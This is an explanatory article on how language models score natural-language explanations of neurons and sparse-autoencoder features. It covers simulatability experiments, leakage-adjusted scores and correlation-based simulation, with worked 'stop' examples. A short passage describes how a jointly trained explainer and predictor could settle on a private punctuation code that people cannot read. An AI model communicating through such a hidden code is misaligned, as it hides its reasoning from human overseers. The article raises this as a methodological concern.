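# Scoring Natural-Language Explanations of Neurons and Features with Language Models

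## What is being scored, and who does the scoring

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe in short, plain phrases what the individual parts of another neural network respond to. One model writes the description. A second model, or a second copy of the first, then tries to apply the description to texts it has not seen, and a numerical score measures how well it does. Researchers use these scores to decide which descriptions to keep, to tune the programs that write them, and to judge whether they have divided the network into sensible parts.

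### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. To do this, it turns each token into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. A neuron is one unit in a layer. It applies a simple function to a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs one activation for each token. The neuron "fires" when that activation is clearly above zero. An explanation of a neuron is a readable approximation of a function from text to a number. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) say in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that a good explanation should cover both the inputs that cause a high activation and the inputs that do not.

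Neurons are often hard to explain because a single one can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. One suspected cause is that a network may have more things to represent than it has neurons, and so spreads each of them over a combination of neurons.

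A neuron can come to respond to several contexts even without crowding. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model gets A right and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss (the penalty that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training favours the neuron that fires on both because it gives the lower loss.

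The common remedy is to explain directions in the space of activations instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds candidate directions. Its first half, the encoder, takes the list of activations x at some point in the subject model and computes a much longer list of values f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, with every negative value set to zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds x from them:

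x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant and each d is a fixed direction. Each direction, together with its value, is a feature, and the value is the feature's activation on that token. Training reduces the difference between x and the rebuilt copy, and penalises large values of f, which pushes nearly all of them to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values. Both methods express the activations at each token as a sum of a few active features from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning.

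The number of features determines who can label them. Bricken and colleagues focused on a run that decomposed 512 neurons into 4,096 features, few enough for a patient team to look through. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need a century to label them. In mid-2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that automatically interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small and old OpenAI model, would cost $1,300 in fees with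 an open model.

### Subject model, explainer and scorer

Automatic description of single units began with image-processing networks. Network Dissection (David Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared each unit with the labels in an annotated set of images, and MILAN (Evan Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) generated free-form phrases for the image regions that activate a unit. The large early effort for language models was OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2.

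That work divided the task into three roles, which most later work keeps. The subject model is the network whose neurons or features are being explained. The explainer is the model or person that writes the explanation. The scorer, or judge model, uses the explanation to make predictions about texts, and the score measures how good those predictions are. A scorer that predicts an activation for every token, as in OpenAI's method, is called a simulator. The models can differ greatly in size. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in a set of course notes titled *Automated Interpretability*, point out that OpenAI's subject model had 1.5 billion parameters, while GPT-4, which served as both explainer and simulator, probably had more than a thousand times as many. The explainer and scorer are often the same model.

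Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) use a typical three-step process in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first ran the subject model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they then showed the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 activating snippets of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. For one feature, the snippets included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the explanation began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return". Finally, a scorer received this explanation and a batch of other snippets, some activating and some not, and answered one or zero for whether each snippet activated the feature.

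The scorer is never given the true activations, and the test texts should be different from those given to the explainer. Oikarinen and colleagues insist on separate test texts because a description can fit forty snippets by chance.

A low score may mean that the explainer missed the pattern, that the scorer misapplied a good description, or that no good short description exists. OpenAI raised the last possibility about its own results, noting that a neuron might represent many concepts at once, or a single concept for which people have no word.

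Wording alone is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, one feature from an SAE for GPT-2 Small has two automatically generated explanations. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced "phrases related to continuous or uninterrupted actions", and GPT-4o mini produced "instances of the word 'stop' in various contexts". Both sound plausible, but they describe quite different sets of texts.

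### What makes it fire, and what it does

Explanations also differ in whether they describe which texts make a feature active (input-side) or how the feature changes what the model writes (output-side). OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might signal to later layers that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. "Fires on full stops" is true in both cases but doesn't specify which effect the neuron has.

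The two claims need different evidence. Checking an input-side description only requires running the subject model on texts and reading off the activations. Checking an output-side description requires changing the feature's value while the model runs and seeing what happens to the text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) state both claims in strict form in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The claim about inputs is that the neuron fires on all and only the strings that refer to some concept. The claim about causes is that the neuron is a causal mediator of that concept, so the model's use of the concept runs through the neuron and changes when the neuron's activation changes.

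Bricken and colleagues wanted both kinds of description for each feature, and wanted the two to be consistent. In practice, a single label often has to serve as both. A recent explainer prompt on Neuronpedia gives the explainer the tokens on which a feature fires most strongly and the ten output tokens it promotes most, so the resulting label may describe either what activates the feature or what the feature promotes.

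### The "stop" feature and the basic statistics

An explanation of a feature can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI illustrates both errors with a feature that fires on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". "The word stop" is too broad because it also covers bus stops and stop signs, and "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "won't stop". The right description is "stop after don't or won't". The example is based on a real neuron. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in the technical paper behind OpenAI's release, credit their co-author Leo Gao with discovering the "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the explanations were too broad. Gao and colleagues later gave its triggers as "don't stop" and "can't stop", and EleutherAI's version replaces "can't" with "won't".

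Suppose there are twenty test texts. Ten activate the feature, of which six contain "don't stop" and four contain "won't stop". The other ten do not activate it, of which five contain "stop" in some other context and five do not contain the word. Suppose too that the scorer always applies each explanation correctly, so any error comes from the explanation.

Recall is the share of the activating texts that the explanation picks out. "Stop after don't" picks out six of the ten, so its recall is 0.6. Precision is the share of the picked-out texts that activate the feature. "The word stop" picks out fifteen texts, ten of them correctly, so its precision is 0.67. The names cause some confusion in this literature. Templeton and colleagues check for "specificity", by which they mean that the relevant concept is reliably present whenever the feature is active. Under Oikarinen and colleagues' definitions,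 that is a form of recall, and an explanation as uninformative as "English text" could pass the check for many features.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a scorer's accuracy on the activating texts and its accuracy on the non-activating texts. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. Balanced accuracy is more informative than plain accuracy when the two groups differ in size. EleutherAI tested each explanation on 50 activating and 20 non-activating texts. A scorer that answered "yes" to all 70 would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5.

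Some scorers give a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. They can be evaluated with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random activating text gets a higher value than a random non-activating one. Chance is again 0.5. If two activating texts get 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-activating texts get 0.6 and 0.1, the activating text has the higher value in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC equals balanced accuracy if each tied pair counts as half.

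The Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers, here the predicted and true activations, rise and fall together. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when multiplying one list by a positive number and adding a constant gives exactly the other, and 0 when the lists have no linear relation. So predictions of 0, 0, 5 for true activations of 0, 0, 8 have a correlation of 1. The table's correlation for the twenty texts counts "active" as 1 and "inactive" as 0.

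| Explanation | Texts picked out | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 15 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| "stop after don't" | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| "stop after don't or won't" | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The broad explanation, "the word stop", scores lower here only because five of the test texts contain "stop" in another setting. If those five were replaced with texts that lack the word, it would score 1.00 in every column, the same as the correct explanation. Gao and colleagues describe a similar result for the original neuron, where an explanation covering every instance of "stop" got a high score under OpenAI's 2023 method, which they say depends disproportionately on recall.

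Turning activations into ones and zeros discards information about their strength. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activations are essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. Unlike a yes-or-no test, a correlation can reward an explanation for capturing that gradation. Paulo and colleagues accept this loss, arguing that an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it fires at all. They think an explanation should work first of all as a classifier that separates activating from non-activating texts.

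The same scheme covers polysemantic units, which Oikarinen and colleagues model as an "or" of several concepts. An explanation that names only one of the concepts is too narrow, just as "stop after don't" is. If the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean fires on every instance of each, and the four are equally common among its activating texts, then the explanation "Korean text" has perfect precision and a recall of 0.25. SAEs have reduced this problem but not removed it. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) finds that automatic explanations of SAE features still tend to be too broad and fail to account for polysemanticity.

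## The older test: can a person predict the model from the explanation?

Well before GPT-4 was used to label neurons, researchers graded explanations of a model's decisions by having a person read them and then predict what the model would do with other inputs. Neuron scoring uses the same central idea but omits some of the controls in those experiments.

### Simulatability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) used "simulatability" for a strict kind of transparency. A model is simulatable in his sense if a person can contemplate the whole of it at once. The person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The person works from the model itself, without an explanation, so the model has to be small. Size matters more than type, and Lipton noted that a deep decision tree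 or a long list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

He distinguished simulatability from decomposability, where each part of the model has its own intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". He also distinguished it from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. A neuron label is probably best seen as a post-hoc attempt at decomposability, since it attaches a meaning to one part of the network. The usual test of the label, however, comes from simulatability.

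In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) turned simulation into an experimental task that includes an explanation. In forward simulation, a person receives the explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the model's output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

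Doshi-Velez and Kim also counted an existing test for topic models as forward simulation. Topic models sort the words of a text collection into themes, and in the test a person looks for the difference between a model's real output and a corrupted version of it. Fuzzing, in which a scorer tells correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones, is similar.

### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Forward simulation, as originally worded, can be too easy. LIME, a popular explanation method, fits a simple linear model to a network's behaviour around one input and lists the most important words or variables with their weights. It also shows the predicted output, so a person who has the LIME explanation of an input can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore designed a test in which people saw explanations for some inputs and predicted the model's outputs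 for others.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten came back for a second test with a new dataset and method. In total, the students made 2,166 predictions about the outputs of two kinds of classifier. One labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative and was right about 81% of the time. The other used tabular records of individuals to predict whether each earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right about 83% of the time.

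Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, and the model will very probably make the same prediction on any input that meets the rule. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that turn the input into one the model classifies differently. Prototype is a classifier. It assigns an input to the class of the most similar known example and shows that example as the explanation. Composite combines the other four.

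The forward test had four stages:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output for the same new inputs a second time.

The effect of the explanations is the accuracy at stage 4 minus the accuracy at stage 2. The counterfactual test also had two rounds. In both, participants saw an input, its true label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. In the second round they also saw an explanation of the original prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim had described a test in which people would invent the edits themselves, but Hase and Bansal thought supplying the edits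 made the test easier to run at scale.

Hase and Bansal also controlled for guessing. The review classifier was right 81% of the time, so a participant who ignored the explanations and judged each review's sentiment correctly would match the classifier on 81% of ordinary reviews. They chose inputs so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half, which means this strategy would match it only 50% of the time. They also chose the edits so that half changed the model's prediction. Participants had to answer every item, because otherwise a method that explains only a few easy cases would look better than it is.

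The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The text and tabular columns each combine both tests, and the two test columns each combine both kinds of data, so each response counts once in each pair of columns.

| | Text | Tabular | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
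| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only the two figures in bold, LIME on tabular data (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032), differ from zero at the 5% level. Twenty comparisons at that level would produce one such result on average even if no explanation helped anyone, so this is fairly weak evidence for either method. The other methods may still have real benefits that the study was too small to detect, since the 95% confidence intervals extend 8 to 13 points on either side. Showing four explanations together did not clearly help, and participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they got an item right.

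One of the successes shows what a useful explanation looks like. The classifier labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", and was also labelled positive. Three of six participants predicted this before seeing explanations, and five of six did after seeing explanations from LIME or Prototype. LIME had given positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which both survived the edit. In a failed case, the edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary". Anchor's whole explanation was the word "bittersweet", so it could not help participants predict the label of the edited version.

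### Label leakage

Hase and Bansal's explanations were mostly weights, rules and examples. Explanations in ordinary sentences bring another problem, called label leakage, in which the explanation gives away the model's output whether or not it describes any reason for it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. A multiple-choice question asked what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and the choices were passing out, death and exhaustion. The model's explanation was that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted. A reader can pick "exhaustion" from that explanation without having seen the question.

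Good explanations often leak, so leakage is not a fault in itself. Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset of commonsense questions and about 97% on SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences are logically related. They were concerned that you can't tell from a simulator's accuracy whether an explanation is informative about the input or only repeats the output.

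They replaced the human predictor with T5, a language model from Google, and trained it to predict another model's answers. During training they randomly removed either the input or the explanation. The same simulator could then make predictions from the input alone, from the explanation alone, or from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator gets the answer right from the explanation alone. Within each group, leaking and non-leaking, the gain is

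gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

and the leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) is the plain average of the two gains:

LAS = ½ (gain on leaking examples + gain on non-leaking examples)

Suppose a model explains 100 answers, and 90 of the explanations leak. On those 90, the simulator gets 72 right from the input alone and all 90 with the explanation, a gain of 20 percentage points. On the other 10, it gets 7 right from the input alone and only 5 with the explanation, a loss of 20 points. Overall accuracy rises from 79% to 95%, but the LAS is zero because it gives the two groups' changes equal weight.

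The results on the commonsense questions were similar. Using explanations from a model trained jointly to answer questions and explain its answers, the simulator predicted 92.3% of that model's outputs. Using explanations written by people, it predicted only 90.1% of the people's answers. After the adjustment, the human explanations had a LAS of 14.7 and the model's had −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. Another model wrote an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one. The simulator predicted fewer of its outputs (88.5%), but its explanations had a LAS of 10.3.

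When 97% of explanations leak, half of the adjusted score depends on the remaining 3%, so a few examples can change it substantially. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) raised that case in *Evaluating Explanations* and doubted that averaging over the two groups solves the problem at all. They proposed removing the explanation before the test.

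### A trained student in place of the person

Pruthi and colleagues describe explanation as a kind of teaching. In their analogy, a student studies past university applications and their outcomes to learn to predict the admissions committee's decisions. If the committee's comments on those applications are useful, a student who has read them should predict future decisions better than one who has seen only the applications and outcomes. A comment such as "We received far too many applications" would not help.

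In the automated version, the teacher is the model being explained, and the student is a second model trained to copy its outputs. One copy of the student trains on inputs and outputs only, and another also gets the teacher's explanations. Both copies then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs without seeing any explanations, so an explanation can't leak the answer to a test item. The value of the explanations is how much more the second copy agrees with the teacher than the first does.

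In the main experiment, the teacher was a film-review classifier that was right 93.5% of the time. Each explanation marked the 10% of words that a method ranked as most important. In one version of the training, a penalty pushed the student's attention (the weights that set how much each word contributes to its calculation) towards the marked words. With 2,000 training reviews, a student without explanations matched the teacher on 92.6% of new reviews. Agreement rose to 95.2% when the teacher's attention chose the marked words, and to 93.6% with integrated gradients. It stayed at 92.6% with LIME and was 92.4% with randomly marked words.

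Pruthi and colleagues also tested an older kind of student network that has no attention and learned from the explanations by predicting which words they marked. With 8,000 reviews, attention-based explanations raised its agreement from 85.1% to 88.3%. This suggests that attention did not do well only because the training penalty also works through attention.

They also built an explanation designed to cheat. It marked the opening words of a review if the teacher's output was positive and the next words if it was negative, whatever those words were. This code would get a perfect score on any test that shows the explanation to the predictor. On their test, the student scored 88.3%, which was worse than with no explanation.

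Another loophole is an explanation that lists every weight in the teacher, which would let a student copy the teacher exactly. Pruthi and colleagues closed this loophole by allowing only forms of explanation that people can understand, such as marked words, and by using students with different architectures from the teacher. The choice of student still affected how explanation methods ranked. Across pairs of students and training methods, the rank correlation between the resulting rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

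Pruthi and colleagues gave a similar task to 30 crowdworkers. Each worker saw 40 reviews with the teacher's outputs and explanations, then predicted the teacher's output on 20 new reviews, half of which the teacher had got wrong. Accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random words. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that random words are better for people. But it also found no benefit for people like the one attention gave the trained students. The researchers suspected that people struggle to learn how a model behaves from a few fixed examples, whereas a program can train on thousands.

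### From a model's output to a neuron's activation

Neuron scoring keeps the principle behind all of these experiments, that an explanation is good if someone can use it to make predictions, but changes the rest of the design.

| | Test with people | Leakage-adjusted score | Trained student | Neuron or feature scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is predicted | A classifier's output | A model's answer | A model's output | The activation of one internal unit |
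| Who predicts | Undergraduates | T5, trained for the task | A model trained for the task | Usually a general-purpose language model |
| What an explanation covers | One decision | One decision | One decision | One unit, over all texts |
| When the predictor has it | While studying examples, or beside the original input | During the test | In training only | During the test |
| Baseline | The same people before explanations | The same simulator without the explanation | The same student without explanations, and with random or trivial ones | Often chance alone |

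An explanation of a single answer can leak that answer by restating it. A neuron's label has to apply to dozens of test texts, none of which the explainer should have seen, so a label such as "Stop after don't or won't" can't contain the result for any particular text. Using separate test texts therefore provides part of the control for leakage that LAS provides for single answers.

The target of prediction also changed from outputs that users care about, such as a loan classifier's decisions, to activity inside the model. Someone who can predict when one of GPT-2's neurons will fire still can't predict the model's next word. In Lipton's terms, a high score for a label supports a claim about one component, and even a complete set of good labels wouldn't make the network small enough to simulate in his original sense.

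The loss of the no-explanation baseline matters more for the scores, and current definitions leave it out. In the detection test in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, the scorer reads the explanation and sorts texts it has not seen into activating and non-activating ones, and its score is compared with chance, 0.5. If a scorer gets 0.80 with the explanation but would get 0.70 with a blank in its place, the explanation has added 0.10, not 0.30. The credits for OpenAI's 2023 project list baselines that used explanations written by people and explanations built from token lookup. Comparing against these shows which explanation is better, but not how much the simulator could predict without one.

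Perhaps the baseline seemed unnecessary for neurons. A predictor can guess the sentiment of a film review from general knowledge, but nobody knows in advance what an arbitrary neuron responds to. For the older kind of target, general knowledge can have a large effect on scores. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, using samples in which the classifier was right half the time. With only a description of the task and the names of the classes, the simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Always giving the true label would have scored 0.5, so a simulator that scored 0.7 reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier.

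Explanations then added little. Three of the four simulators did slightly better with them, and the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse. On one set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with "Dentistry, teeth" and similar terms, while another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as a concept opposed to it. Both methods had the same average score, 0.712. The gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the simulators' general knowledge helped less.

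One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the simulator has to learn the classes from the prompt. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately empty explanation that gives only each class's real name. This explanation scored highest of all the concept-based methods, because it let the simulators match the labels to the real names and solve the task themselves again. The simulators had at most about 15 billion parameters and did no explicit reasoning, so larger models might make better use of explanations.

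Neurons have no familiar class names, so this shortcut doesn't carry over to them directly, but others may. The way researchers assemble the test texts can reveal which ones activate the feature, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) recommends that benchmarks report, beside every score, how well the best rule does without the explanation. Researchers also still use the old control for its original purpose. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests explanations of a question-answering model's answers by having the predictor guess the model's answer to a changed question, first without the explanation and then with it.

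### Does successful prediction show understanding?

Hase and Bansal value simulatability because, in their view, a person who can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs understands why the model produces its outputs. This inference is open to doubt even when the predictor is human, since a person could predict every activation of OpenAI's full-stop neuron without knowing how it affects the model's output. Correct predictions show that the person has grasped a pattern in the inputs, and an input-side description covers only that pattern.

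People can also predict correctly for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which tests language models' explanations of their own answers, addresses this by treating simulation as logical entailment. Annotators judge whether the original question, answer and explanation together imply an answer to a new question. If they don't, the new question is not counted. Hase and Bansal instead required a prediction for every item, which avoids favouring narrow explanations but allows guessing. Detection tests for features also require an answer for every text.

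When the predictor is a language model, the argument also assumes that any wording that is enough for the model is enough for a person. This is fairly plausible, because the explanations are short English phrases and the scorer learned English from text that people wrote. If "stop after don't or won't" lets a language model pick out the right texts, a person could surely do so with the same five words. People would also be far too slow to check millions of features, and they bring their own preconceptions to the task, as Pruthi and colleagues point out.

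The objection is that a model may be able to use wording that a person could not. Pruthi and colleagues describe how this could happen in an earlier proposal, in which an explainer and a predictor train together. The pair could settle on a code in which a full stop means "positive" and a comma means "negative". The predictor would then always be right, but a person would see only punctuation. Hase and colleagues found a milder gap between human and model readers, which they discuss as "pragmatic drift". People were better at predicting people's answers from their explanations, and models were better at predicting models' answers. The difference averaged 12.8 percentage points. They warned that training explanations to help a simulator might widen this gap.

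In ordinary neuron scoring, the explainer and scorer are unlikely to share a private code, because the scorer is a general-purpose model that was never trained with the explainer. The risk grows when the same model does both jobs, or when researchers generate many candidate explanations and keep the one that scores highest. Selecting by score favours whatever helps the scorer, including phrases that a person would find vague or misleading. It could also favour long lists of tokens, which a language model can apply easily but a person would struggle to remember.

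Doshi-Velez and Kim thought tests that replace people with a stand-in were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the stand-in, though they also allowed such tests for methods still at an early stage. OpenAI ran experiments with people for its 2023 paper, in which contractors wrote and evaluated explanations of neurons.

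## Scoring by simulated activations

OpenAI's contractors could evaluate explanations for only a small share of GPT-2's neurons. For the rest, the 2023 project relied on an automatic simulation score, which is the correlation between a neuron's true activations and those GPT-4 predicted from the explanation.

### From a neuron to a score

The subject model was GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. As Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and recorded each neuron's activation at every token. The five excerpts with a neuron's highest activations then went to the explainer, GPT-4. (Atkinson and Feucht give slightly different figures, 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.)

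GPT-4 received each excerpt as a list with one token per line and the neuron's activation beside it. OpenAI rescaled the positive activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 10 was the highest value in the excerpts. The prompt also included a few other neurons with finished explanations, and GPT-4 completed the explanation for the new one.

In the second step, GPT-4 acted as the simulator. It received the explanation and a set of new excerpts, and had to supply a number from 0 to 10 for each token. The instructions warned that most activations would be 0. OpenAI did not simply take the number that GPT-4 thought most likely. It took the probability p(k) that GPT-4 gave to each number k, rescaled these probabilities so that they added up to 1, and computed the expected value:

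s = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 10·p(10)

If GPT-4 gives "0" a probability of 0.2, "6" 0.3 and "8" 0.5, the simulated activation is the probability-weighted average, 5.8. When the probability is spread across several numbers, the simulated activation therefore falls between the lowest and the highest.

The last step compares the simulated activations s with the true activations a. The score is their Pearson correlation,

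r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²]

where ā and s̄ are the means and each sum runs over all tokens of all test excerpts together. This differs from computing a correlation for each excerpt and averaging the results. With pooled tokens, a simulator gains from knowing that one excerpt excites the neuron more than another, even if it puts the activation on the wrong words. In OpenAI's released data, a rule that uses only the order in which the files list the excerpts outscores GPT-4's simulator, as *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports.

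### One token at a time or all at once

The obvious way to simulate activations is to prompt the model separately for each token, giving it the text up to and including that token and asking for the token's activation. Scoring one explanation of a neuron on ten 64-token excerpts then takes 640 prompts.

OpenAI's more efficient method simulates the activations for a whole excerpt in one pass. The prompt lists every token, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token at every position in its prompt, so OpenAI's program can read off the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 10 just before each "unknown", and GPT-4 doesn't have to write anything. GPT-4's prediction for a token depends only on the text up to that token, which is reasonable because GPT-2's activations can't depend on later tokens either.

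Both methods need access to the simulator's probabilities, which companies often withhold. Lee and colleagues could not use GPT-4 as a simulator for this reason, so they used GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce found in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that the same requirement ruled out most proprietary models. The scorer can instead write out its predicted activations as an ordinary list, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* does with Google's Gemini Flash. Without the probabilities, however, the expected value can't be calculated, so the score depends on whichever numbers the scorer happens to write.

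### Random texts and top-activating texts

Random excerpts show how a neuron behaves on ordinary text, which seems to make them the fairest test, but many neurons rarely fire. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. Five random 64-token excerpts contain 320 tokens in total, so the feature has at most about a 3% chance of firing in any of them. If it never fires, the true activations are all the same, the denominator of the correlation is zero, and the score is undefined.

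OpenAI therefore reported two scores. The random-only score uses random excerpts, and the top-and-random score adds new excerpts on which the neuron fires strongly, usually five of each kind. Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason for the mixed set, which is that a polysemantic neuron may have no short explanation that covers everything it does. They argue that testing mostly on its strongest activations shows how well the method might work if someone solved that problem.

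Half of the test texts are random because a vague explanation that predicts high values everywhere would lose little if every text activated the neuron. Choi and colleagues use 20 top-activating excerpts and five random ones, and say they include the random ones to penalise broad descriptions. The "stop" feature shows the extent of this penalty.

### Ten tokens

The text "Don't stop now. I won't stop at this stop" has ten tokens if "Don't", "won't" and the full stop each count as one. The feature's activation is 8 on the "stop" after "Don't" and 6 on the "stop" after "won't", and it does not fire on the last "stop". In this example, the simulator predicts 10 wherever the explanation applies and 0 elsewhere.

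| | Don't | stop | now | . | I | won't | stop | at | this | stop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| "the word stop" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.75 |
| "stop after don't" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| "stop after don't or won't" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

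For the broad explanation, "the word stop", the true activations have a mean of 1.4 and the predictions have a mean of 3. The numerator is 98 and the two sums in the denominator are 80.4 and 210, so the score is 98 / √(80.4 × 210) ≈ 0.75. The right explanation scores slightly below 1 because the simulator predicts the same value both times the neuron fires, although the true values are 8 and 6.

If the last word changes so that the text ends "I won't stop at this corner", the broad explanation and the right one lead to the same predictions, so both score 0.99. The narrow explanation, "stop after don't", still scores 0.78 because it misses a real firing.

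Top-activating excerpts are nearly always like the second version of the text, because they are selected for how strongly the feature fires in them. A passage about a bus stop doesn't activate the feature, so it is left out unless it happens to contain "don't stop" as well. Random excerpts could include plain "stop", but if it makes up one token in 10,000, five random excerpts have only about a 3% chance of containing it. Random excerpts do lower the score of an explanation such as "English verbs", which would predict a 10 dozens of times in ordinary text, but they rarely separate "the word stop" from the right answer. EleutherAI also describes this bias towards recall.

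The score depends heavily on the number of near misses in the test. In a long text with the same two firings and n plain uses of "stop", the broad explanation scores about 1.4 / √(2 + n). For the same explanation and feature, that is 0.81 with one plain "stop", 0.53 with five and 0.30 with twenty. An explanation that scores 0.81 could therefore do badly on a collection of ordinary sentences containing "stop".

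### Calibration and the ablation score

Simulated activations are on the scale set by the prompt, which may be quite different from the range of the neuron's own activations. Calibration converts a simulated value s to the neuron's scale, typically by fitting a straight line, true ≈ α·s + β. For the right explanation in the ten-token text, the least-squares fit has α = 0.7 and β = 0, so each predicted 10 becomes a 7. For the broad explanation, each 10 becomes about 4.7, because the true activation was 0 at one of the three tokens where it predicted 10. Calibration does not change the correlation as long as α is positive, but it matters if someone wants to put the simulated values back into the network.

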